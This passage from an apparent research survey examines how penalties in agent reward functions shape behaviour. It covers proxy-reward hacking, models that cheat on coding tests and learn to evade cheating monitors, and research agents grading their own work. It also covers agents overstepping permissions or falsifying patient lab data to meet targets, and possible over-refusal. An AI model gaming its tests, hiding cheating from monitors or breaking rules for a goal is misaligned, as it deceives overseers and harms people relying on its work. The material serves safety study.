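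The second version treats the requested length as a maximum. A correct answer of exactly that length earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more and a longer one earns less. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length.

The exact-length model scored about 1% below the same model trained without length control. The maximum-length model matched the model without length control, often using far fewer tokens than the exact-length model. Both scored 20 to 25 points higher than a method that cuts the reasoning off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, so training taught the model to plan for a short answer. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger developer using the same two rewards, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

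A penalty on total length doesn't indicate which steps to drop, and *APR* (2026) warns that such penalties may remove necessary reasoning. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step raises the model's probability of reaching the correct answer, and puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. Reasoning became 64.3% shorter and accuracy improved by 5.7%. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes adjusting the length penalty during training according to the model's accuracy.

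### Checks and escalations under cost pressure

A penalty on tool calls can train an agent to skip a useful check if the grader misses the errors that the check prevents. Suppose a correct refund is worth 1, each tool call reduces the reward by 0.01, and one extra call lets the refund agent catch a wrong amount in 3% of cases. The check is worth 0.03 to the shop, three times the penalty. But if the grader misses 90% of errors, the check adds only 0.003 to the average reward, which is less than the penalty, so training discourages it.

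There is only indirect evidence that this happens. The judge model had labelled as necessary 21% of the calls that CARE-PO's 9B agent stopped making at low effort. Ye and colleagues also count re-verifying a confirmed result as waste, so some lost checks would be counted as savings. In *L1*, words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones, but a model can write "let me check" without checking anything. The stepwise penalty probably discourages some checks too, since a check that finds no mistake may barely change the probability of the correct answer.

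These experiments mostly used questions with a known answer, where dropping an important check should lower the accuracy score. The refund agent's identity check is more likely to be dropped because the success test doesn't cover it. None of the experiments measured how a penalty on calls affects that kind of check.

A penalty can also lead an agent to investigate more when it applies to payouts. In one conversation published by Gao and colleagues, the agent asks for a photo of a cold crepe and the time since delivery before it offers a voucher. The agent is penalized for giving vouchers, and these questions help it decide which customers should get one. The researchers picked this example, and they don't report how often the agent investigates with and without the penalty.

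These studies provide no direct evidence about escalation, because none of them counts how often pressure to use fewer resources stops an agent from handing a case to a human. The food-delivery agent had no way to hand over a case. In another published conversation, it promises to report a cold pudding to the restaurant, although it could only chat and issue vouchers. The judge model gave that conversation full marks for communication and logic.

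A penalty for using human attention could easily suppress escalation. Suppose a supervisor resolves every case the agent hands over, and the agent's reward for each is 1 minus a penalty for the supervisor's time. The refund agent gets 80% of its hard cases right, so if the grader catches every error, escalating those cases is worthwhile at any penalty below 0.2. With the weak grader, acting alone earns 0.98, as before, so escalating is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.02.

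Companies have a similar incentive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical model, predicts that automation will keep getting cheaper while expert checking remains scarce, and that this will push firms to deploy unverified work. A designer can at least keep that pressure out of the reward by excluding required checks and justified escalations from C.

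## Experiments with flawed rewards and with penalties for cheating

Better rule checkers, smaller override penalties and a resource count that leaves out required checks each fix one part of the reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) found that an imperfect reward is almost never safe to optimize, even with extra penalty terms, if the agent can randomize its actions.

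### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse and colleagues compare a proxy reward with the true reward, which scores every outcome exactly as the designer values it. They call the pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. An agent could then switch from one policy to the other and earn more proxy reward but less true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms gets a higher reward than another while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

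For the refund agent, suppose a violation really costs the shop 0.5 but the designer sets λ to 0.4.

| Procedure | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Check every customer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Skip every check | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |

Both columns rank the options in the same order, so the wrong weight does no harm if these are the agent's only options. Any λ from 0.3 to 0.9 would be just as safe. But the agent could also check 75% of customers and refuse the rest at random, which scores 0.45 under either reward. That is higher than the score for skipping every check under the true reward but lower under the proxy, so the pair is hackable. Only λ = 0.5 removes every reversal of this kind.

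The general result covers any environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent may use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or gives them all the same score. The simplest version of the proof works like the refund example. Any policy has the same value as some random mixture of the best and worst policies. In the example, skipping every check has the same true value as a mixture with 67% checking, but the same proxy value as one with 83% checking. If we compare skipping with the mixture halfway between, at 75% checking, the true reward and the proxy rank the two in opposite orders.

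Considering only policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't guarantee that any imperfect proxy is safe. For a finite list of policies, though, at least one imperfect proxy is always safe. Language models choose their words at random, so this exception probably doesn't cover them.

The result still applies when penalties are added, because S − λV − μH − κC is a single reward. The sum is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the designer does, which requires the right weights and the right counts. Sometimes no weight is enough. For example, a name and zip code might match two customers, and the rule checker might record no violation whichever one the agent pays.

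Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find it. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking, and wrote in 2022 that designers had usually been able to avoid it in practice. They advise using such rewards to train an agent in a controlled setting and validating the agent before deploying it.

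### Correlations that training breaks

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking by its result. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when an agent optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and describes it as less strict than the earlier one.

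In a traffic simulator, high average speed normally goes with short commutes. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving freely while the cars on the ramps never finish their commutes. Human drivers rarely do this, so data from human driving didn't show that the correlation could fail.

The refund agent does something similar if it starts out skipping half its checks. Task success per episode then has a correlation of about 0.83 with the shop's true value, which subtracts 0.5 for each violation. Training on success alone makes the agent skip every check, which lowers the true value from 0.50 to 0.40 per episode. A high correlation before training is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on.

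Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

r is the correlation under the base policy. The two Δ terms are the changes in true and proxy reward, in standard deviations. χ² measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's, and it grows very fast when the agent does things the base policy rarely did. For the refund agent that always skips, χ² is 1 and the proxy reward rises by 0.35 standard deviations. Under the formula, the true reward could fall by up to 0.26, and it actually falls by 0.24.

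This suggests penalizing unfamiliar behavior rather than named violations. The designer subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, and the theorem gives the multiple. With that multiple, the refund agent would keep skipping exactly half its checks. It would avoid the loss but learn nothing useful. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out hacking but doesn't guarantee improvement.

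Agents usually improved in experiments. The table shows the true reward in five environments. Each figure is the median of five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy and familiarity penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
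| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The results with the penalty are for the best of several penalty weights in each environment. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the weight that way.

Many developers already penalize a language model for choosing words that its earlier version was unlikely to choose. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this kind of penalty can fail when an agent acts over many steps. In the insulin simulator, each dose was only slightly smaller than normal, but the reductions added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing unusual actions worked nearly as well as penalizing unusual situations in traffic, but it didn't improve on the base policy with insulin.

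They also object to constraints as a solution, which Skalse and colleagues had listed among the alternatives to maximizing a reward. They argue that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and weights. This objection is fair where nobody has yet thought of the failure, but it seems too dismissive if the requirement is an identity check that the shop has already written down.

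### More capable agents, worse results

The traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators come from an earlier paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In it, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in these simulators and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some cases they also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

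On five of the nine rewards, agents that were better at earning the proxy reward earned less true reward, and on four of those the change was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, cars controlled by small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Proxy reward rose sharply and true reward fell sharply, so a designer who had tested only the small networks would have expected the larger ones to drive better.

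Four of the flawed rewards included the right considerations but gave one of them too little weight, much like a λ that is too low. As the networks grew, only the traffic reward that penalized lane changes too lightly caused harm, with an abrupt drop in the true reward. The other three, which had too small a penalty for acceleration, for the health effects of the pandemic, or for jerky movement in the game, did not. In the game, however, longer training on the flawed reward eventually lowered the true reward, after both had risen for a while.

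Another Riverraid reward paid the agent for staying alive and penalized it for shooting. Most of the larger agents learned to dodge enemies, and their game scores went up. But some found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running. This let them survive without firing, which is another example of the inaction trap.

Laidlaw and colleagues later saw the same collapse in all three simulators, but they also showed that a suitable penalty could prevent it. Whether an agent counts as misaligned in the insulin task depends on what the researcher calls the true reward. Pan and colleagues trained on the patient's health risk and used the cost of treatment as the true goal, so an agent that gave safer but more expensive treatment counted as misaligned. Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse, using health as the true goal and a proxy that prioritized saving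 money on insulin.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward, where the reward depends only on outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions almost any such reward leads to disaster, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In their example, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid. Only a very competent agent could do great harm there, because one that did nothing would leave the grid as it is, and one that acted at random would struggle to get a change accepted.

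The same theory implies that an agent of limited ability can be both safe and useful, even with a flawed reward. The theorem assumes perfect optimization, which current training doesn't achieve, so it is little help in judging how close any present system is to the danger. It is still a reason to retest a reward whenever the agent trained on it improves.

### Whether cheating spreads

A coding agent that rigs its tests fails at its task, but it would be a bigger problem if learning to cheat also changed its behavior elsewhere. The best-known evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they trained on Anthropic's real production coding environments and added finetuning on synthetic documents. The resulting misalignment was strong and consistent. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*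 (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) cites a result in which learning to exploit coding rewards coincided with broader misalignment and attempted sabotage in 12% of cases in one safety-research evaluation.

The synthetic documents may matter a great deal. They give the model facts about how its code will be run and tested, as ordinary training text might. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, is similarly cautious, saying that local shortcuts grow "in some cases" into wider patterns such as modelling the evaluator.

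One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions during training but not the reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes an inoculation prompt that tells the model to cheat whenever it can, because this helps the developers find weak environments, and describes cheating as helpful. The idea is that the model then learns to cheat because it was asked to, rather than learning a general habit of ignoring what people want. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that finetuning on synthetic documents doesn't provide this protection.

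Remedies can also appear to work better than they do. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common interventions, misalignment can remain but show only when particular triggers appear in the context. If so, a model could pass a standard safety test and still misbehave when its instructions resemble those from training. A designer who adds a penalty for cheating therefore has to test the agent in varied settings as well as count how often it cheats on the training tasks.

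### Penalties for detected cheating

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a penalty for detected cheating on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned some cheating from example solutions. Each attempt identified as a hack lost a fixed number of points. The model's genuine performance dipped early, then recovered and kept improving. Under inoculation prompting, it recovered only partly.

The effect carried over to programming problems outside the training tasks. Larger penalties lowered the rate of cheating from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another. Removing the cheating examples before training worked better and kept cheating near zero throughout. All of these remedies needed some access to the true reward or to information about which attempts were hacks. Designers of real agents often lack both, so the effectiveness of their penalty depends on how accurately they can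 detect cheating.

#### How the detector changes the incentive

A larger λ can make up for a rule checker that misses violations at random. But an agent can usually break a rule in several ways, some easier to detect than others.

Suppose the refund agent has two ways to skip the identity check. The checker flags one 95% of the time and the other 10% of the time. It also wrongly flags 2% of the episodes in which the agent does the identity check. With λ = 1, the expected rewards are as follows.

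| Behavior | Expected reward | Flags per 100 episodes | Real violations per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the check in the obvious way | −0.05 | 95 | 100 |
| Skips the check in the less visible way | 0.80 | 10 | 100 |
| Does the check | 0.58 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that starts with obvious violations earns the most reward by switching to less visible ones. Violations in the designer's log then fall by about 90%, while the true number stays the same.

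If d is the detection rate for the least visible violation and f is the rate of false alarms, then doing the check earns more only when

$$\lambda(d-f) > 0.3$$

In the example, λ has to be above 3.75. If the checker flags correct work as often as it flags the least visible violation, no λ is high enough. The checker's average accuracy can hide this problem because it mostly reflects the violations the agent commits before training, and training changes which violations the agent commits.

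#### A detector that kept working and one that didn't

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experimental test of this in *HACKTRACE*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems. The reward was 1 if the model's code passed the visible tests, minus λψ, where ψ is a detector's score between 0 and 1 for how likely the attempt was to be cheating. A separate judge model identified the actual cheating.

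They compared two detectors. One, HackTrace, reads the model's internal states while the model writes the code. The other reads them after a follow-up question about whether the model responded truthfully. The table covers the first 120 training steps.

| λ | Cheating among passes, HackTrace | Cheating among passes, follow-up question | Honest passes per attempt, HackTrace | Honest passes per attempt, follow-up question |
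|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

Small penalties failed because cheating still earned more than failing honestly. A cheat that passes the tests earns 1 − λψ, where λ is the penalty weight and ψ is the detector's score, while an honest failure with a low score earns about 0. At λ = 0.5, the cheat earns at least 0.5 even when the detector is certain. At λ = 10, it earns more than the honest failure only if ψ is below 0.1. Strong penalties also put honest work at risk, since a correct solution with a score above 0.1 would earn a negative reward. Honest passes didn't fall at λ = 10, so false alarms were probably rare.

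The strong penalty also made the agent more useful. Honest solutions that passed a hidden set of tests rose from 3–6% of attempts to 16–17%. In Yu's experiments, by contrast, a penalized agent stopped using permitted tools. The results may differ because a programming agent can still earn the full reward without cheating, by solving the problem.

Jiang and colleagues then trained against a much simpler detector that only looks at which words appear in the files. Over 240 steps, the detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a random cheat a higher score than a random honest attempt, fell from 0.96 to 0.14. Guessing gives 0.5. The agent had changed the surface wording of its shortcuts, and the detector now scored 339 of 344 as probably honest. Cheating was back to 46% of passing attempts. By then the detector usually rated honest work as more suspicious than cheating, so a larger λ would have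 made things worse.

HackTrace, which was not used in this run, still flagged 96% of those shortcuts. Keeping a second detector out of training is therefore a good way to check whether the first has stopped working. The judge that rescored the search agents in *SafeSearch* served the same purpose.

A model can learn during training to evade a monitor that was highly accurate at the start. Wong and Engels (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found this when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model in a coding environment, both with judge models and with detectors that read internal states. Monitors that gave the model more information to learn from suppressed cheating more strongly, but the model also evaded them more often. Adding easier problems to the training could also reduce cheating, perhaps because the model could then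 earn more reward honestly.

They used these findings to design better monitors for two other tasks, a medical chat in which the model earned reward by flattering the user and a biography task in which it earned reward by inventing facts. Some of the resulting penalties reduced the problem to its level before training. Penalizing what a monitor detects therefore does not always lead to evasion, and the risk depends on the monitor.

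Penalizing cheating that a monitor finds in a model's written reasoning can also make cheating harder to detect, because developers rely on that reasoning to find out what an agent is doing and the penalty may make it less informative. Baker and colleagues (2025) trained against a monitor with access to the model's reasoning, and *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that such training can teach a model to obscure what it is doing. If the monitor then finds less cheating, developers can't tell from its count alone whether the model is cheating less or hiding it better.

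#### Failed attempts count too

A violation term should also count failed attempts to cheat. If an agent deletes a failing test but another test still fails, it earns nothing, and a designer might see no reason to label the attempt as cheating. Jiang and colleagues trained the same kinds of detector either on successful exploits only or on all attempts. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, the detectors trained only on successful exploits recognized attempts with an AUC between 0.13 and 0.65, while those trained on all attempts scored between 0.95 and 1.00. The gap was smaller when the agent couldn't edit the tests.

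This supports defining a violation by what the agent did, whether or not the task succeeded. If the reward function penalizes only successful cheats, an agent can practice cheating without penalty until it gets good at it, and by then the behavior may be hard to remove.

### Research agents that grade their own work

Agents that carry out whole research projects have more opportunities to cheat than agents that write a single function. Huang and colleagues gave 17 language models 38 research tasks and asked them to reach a target score, without telling them to cheat or forbidding it. Each model worked on each task once, for at most 40 turns or an hour. Automatic checks for actions such as reading hidden answers helped an evaluator, who had access to the full record, decide whether the agent had cheated.

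All 17 models cheated on at least three tasks, for a total of 105 cases. The cheating rate was 2.9% on tasks that required a specific working program, such as fast low-level code, and 30.5% on open-ended tasks in which the agent also controlled parts of the evaluation or the report. In one task, every model that took part graded itself with an evaluation it had built. In others, models trained on the test answers or exploited a lenient rule for combining scores.

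The kind of task explained much more of the variation in cheating than the choice of model did. At least for the current generation of agents, this qualifies the earlier finding that more capable agents cheat more. Designers may therefore reduce cheating more by preventing the agent from controlling its own evaluation than by switching models or adding a penalty.

Where a penalty should go also depends on when the cheating starts. Huang and colleagues examined 57 of the cheating runs and could identify the start in 51. The median start was 71% of the way through the run. In 27 of those 51, the agent had just come across something exploitable, such as exposed answers, and in the other 24 its recorded reasoning led to the shortcut. Since most of a typical run was ordinary work, a penalty on the whole episode would discourage that work along with the cheating, while a penalty on the action itself,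 like the one in *RLVP*, would not.

The experiment tested finished models and didn't examine the rewards used to train them, so it can't show which reward produced the behavior. It does show that the training of 17 current models from ten developers hasn't eliminated it.

### How artificial the experiments are

The most common objection to this research is that the experimenters set up the cheating themselves. In the main experiments, Jiang told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary" and, for some problems, that printing the expected answers would count as success. When an early version of the prompt said only that the agent couldn't edit the tests, the agent didn't cheat in any of 160 attempts. In 4,000 attempts with a neutral prompt, it cheated about 1% of the time.

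So the 82% rate without a penalty doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the prompts to bring out the behavior, and that the rate in deployed agents still needs measuring. The comparison between penalties is informative because every version of the agent received the same invitation to cheat. However, cheating may be easier to detect in an agent that has permission to cheat than in one told not to.

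Huang's experiment answers part of the objection, since its agents often cheated without being invited to. But its open-ended tasks have deliberately imperfect graders, and the researchers labelled the results with help from a language model. Pan and colleagues also wrote their own flawed rewards. They reply that they chose simulators with realistic conflicts between goals, and four of their nine flawed rewards did no harm as the networks grew, so the design didn't predetermine the outcome.

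*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tries to separate the effect of a prompt that invites cheating from the effect of the reward. Four open coding models train on 1,461 programming tasks under two setups. In one, the prompt describes the test system's weaknesses. In the other, the models learn about them beforehand from synthetic documents, and the prompt doesn't mention them. In both setups, a weak grader sets the reward, and a strict grader that doesn't affect training measures how many of the passes are real.

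It is less clear whether these results would hold at larger scale. The penalty experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Jiang's lasted between 120 and 360 steps. Companies train much larger models for far longer, which gives an agent more chances to find whatever its detector misses. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test their detector against deliberate attacks, only against the pressure from the penalty itself. A detector needs to work for 360 steps with a small model, but that isn't enough to show it will keep working in larger, longer runs, so a designer would have to keep checking it against fresh labels throughout training.

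## Benchmarks and incident reports on finished agents

Outsiders can usually test commercial agents only after training, and developers keep most of their reward functions private, so these tests can't trace an agent's behavior to a particular penalty. An agent that always checks the customer's identity may have lost reward during training for skipping the check, but it may also have copied examples that included the check or followed instructions in its prompt.

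Unlike outside testers, a developer that investigates an incident can examine the training runs, but it also chooses what to publish.

### Forbidden actions and unfinished work

An agent can break few rules and still leave many tasks unfinished. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 simulated business tasks in areas such as retail, travel and customer support. A language model plays the customer. Each task has its own checks, which may require the agent to call certain tools in a certain order, give the customer the right information and leave the records in the right state. The agent succeeds only if it passes every check.

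In one run, the agent gave a correct reply and called the right tools in the right order, but it processed a $15.50 checkout twice. The customer received 310 loyalty points instead of 155, and only the check on the final records caught the mistake. For four of the systems, Banerjee and colleagues calculated that grading only the reply would have overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

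Of the 555 tasks, 165 also forbid an action, such as calling a particular tool or changing another customer's record. Each system attempted these 165 tasks once, for 2,640 trials in all.

| Result | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 1,764 | 66.8% |
| Broke no prohibition but failed another check | 644 | 24.4% |
| Broke at least one prohibition | 232 | 8.8% |

The agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of trials, and nearly three-quarters of the failures involved no forbidden action. On the 390 tasks without prohibitions, the agents succeeded 82.1% of the time.

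On the tasks with prohibitions, the agents made errors other than breaking a prohibition in at least 24.4% of trials, compared with a total failure rate of 17.9% on the other tasks. This could be a sign of over-refusal, but the tasks with prohibitions may just be harder. Running the same tasks with and without the prohibitions would settle the question.

The 91.2% doesn't measure restraint either. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a forbidden action may be missing because the model decided against it or failed to act, or because the surrounding software never gave it the tool.

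As a reward, this all-or-nothing score would strongly discourage violations when the agent is otherwise likely to succeed, because a single violation would forfeit the whole reward. But an agent that has already missed a required step would lose nothing more by breaking a prohibition, so the designer would still need a separate violation penalty for those cases.

Resource use varied much more than success rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest success rate, 83.6%, and cost about $16 to run on the whole set. Claude Opus 5 came second and cost $191. Reliability was lower than the success rates suggest. Over three rounds, Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate averaged 85.5%, but it completed only 78.2% of the tasks in all three.

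### Agents that succeed by overstepping

An agent harness is the software that gives a language model its tools, sets its permissions and passes messages between agents that work together. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to test whether agents stay within their permissions while they work. Each of its 210 tasks is an ordinary request that comes with tools the agents shouldn't use and records that look relevant but are off limits. In most of the tests, several agents with different permissions share the work. A hidden log tracks every tool call, every record the agents open and every message they send.

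The overall score is

$$\text{adherence} \times (0.7 \times \text{completion} + 0.15 \times \text{valid actions} + 0.15 \times \text{stability})$$

Adherence measures how well the agents stay within their permissions, and stability measures how well they handle planted instructions, vague requests and tool errors. The rest of the score is multiplied by adherence, so finishing more tasks doesn't raise the score of an agent that breaks every boundary. An agent that finishes nothing scores at most 0.3.

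The table shows the ten combinations of model and harness. OpenClaw is an open-source harness that works with many models, while Claude Code and Codex are Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses for their own models.

| Model | Harness | Completion | Adherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| GLM 5V Turbo | OpenClaw | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
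| Kimi K2.6 | OpenClaw | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | OpenClaw | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The paper's text gives the best overall score as 0.32, but its results list 0.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and applying the formula to that model's component scores also gives 0.41.

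Agents that completed more work generally kept to their permissions less. Liu and colleagues suggest that difficult tasks require more tools, records and messages, which give the agent more chances to overstep. Consistent with this, violations increased with the number of actions. In the most common violation, the agent chose a sensible tool but used it on the wrong record. A checker that only compares tool calls with a list of permitted tools would miss this mistake.

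Adherence depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.4's adherence fell from 0.53 in OpenClaw to 0.34 in Codex, where it took many more actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0.38 in OpenClaw to 0.53 in Claude Code. Each model had the same training in both harnesses, so no training penalty can explain the change. Someone who saw only one of a model's two results might easily have credited or blamed the reward function.

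### Searching for violations

Both of these tests use a fixed list of tasks, so they miss any violation that those tasks don't provoke. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a second language model to pose as a customer and search for violations by a simulated flight-booking agent. The agent had 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in dollars and getting confirmation before changing a booking.

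The auditor's reward depends on the severity of each violation it provokes. The auditor gets full credit the first time the agent breaks a rule in a conversation, half credit the second time and nothing after that. Without this limit, it could earn a high reward by repeatedly provoking one easy violation. The reward is also higher for messages that a real customer might write.

In 50 conversations, the best trained auditors got the agent to break 12 of the 20 rules at least once. A much larger model without this training got it to break 7, and a fixed script of test conversations only one. The script did as well as the trained auditors only when an expert supplied the trigger for each rule. A company that tests its agent with a few scripted conversations could therefore miss most of the rules the agent can be led to break. But the 12 rules don't give a violation rate for ordinary use, because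 most customers don't try to cause violations as the auditors did.

Some of the original violations weren't real. A judge model had checked four of the rules for violations, and it agreed with human labels on only 39.6% of 208 examples. One auditor learned to exploit the judge's errors. During training, the number of missing confirmations the judge flagged rose from 133 to 302, but a programmed check confirmed none of them. With programmed checks for all the rules, the best trained auditors' total dropped from 12 to 11 and the untrained model's stayed at 7.

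The booking agent's passivity also limited the auditor's search for violations. In one set of conversations, the agent searched for flights 461 times but made only three bookings. The auditor repeatedly asked for eight seats to test the passenger limit, but the agent never tried to book them. As with the customer-service tasks, the lack of a violation doesn't mean that the agent would follow the rule.

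### Rules that conflict with a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when an agent can't meet a performance target honestly. In one of its 40 scenarios, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The other 25 have lab results just above the limit. The model MiniMax-M2.7 decided without evidence that these results were data entry errors and overwrote them with lower numbers.

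Li and colleagues published the benchmark in December 2025 and later updated it with 2026 models. Each scenario comes in two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only mentions how desirable reaching it is. A panel of language models judged whether each run contained a deliberate violation.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Target only encouraged | Target ordered |
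|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Of the twelve models in the full comparison, nine broke rules in at least 25% of runs. When Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own finished runs, the models labeled between 61% and 96% of their violations as unethical. They may not have recognized every violation at the time, because judging a finished run against written criteria is easier than noticing a problem in the middle of a task.

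The setting mattered as much as the target. In two scenarios that required nearly the same statistical work, the models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when the results were for a journal article and in 4.5% when they were for a grant renewal. A developer who tested only the grant scenario would have thought the models were almost always honest.

Li and colleagues state that the benchmark doesn't support causal claims about training. The results are consistent with rewards that favor success over rules, but the prompts contained the targets, and the agents earned no reward during the test. Comparisons between versions of the same model are also weak evidence about the effect of rewards. The violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI could have changed many things besides the reward.

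The paper nevertheless recommends training agents to treat rules as limits on what they may do, not as penalties to weigh against the task reward. Ramirez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics. The benchmark adds no evidence for this recommendation because it doesn't compare agents trained in these two ways.

### Why the tests disagree

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest adherence of any model Liu and colleagues tested in OpenClaw. Li and colleagues, who tested Opus 4.5 and 4.7 in situations where rules conflicted with a target, found that 4.5 broke rules in only 1.3% of runs and 4.7 in none, so 4.6 probably wouldn't have done badly there. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best adherence but a violation rate of 43.8%.

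The likely reason is that the tests count different things as violations. In HarnessAudit, an agent loses points for opening a record it doesn't need, even if it means no harm. The tests with targets count only deliberate acts, such as falsifying data. An agent can easily be careless about which files it opens and still refuse to fake a lab result.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar disagreements when they ran 18 older models through three other safety tests. The smallest Llama model had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. AgentHarm gives no separate credit for refusing, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails also looks safe. On R-Judge, where models must spot unsafe behavior in records of other agents, the same Llama model correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records.

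R-Judge's main score has a similar flaw. The score is F1, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that calls every record unsafe scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} = 0.69$$

That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that more capable agents are generally less safe. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 across their first seven models, but +0.02 across 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. HarnessAudit compared only seven models in the same harness, so the trade-off between completion and adherence might also disappear in a larger test.

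### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's investigation, and a technical report gives more detail.

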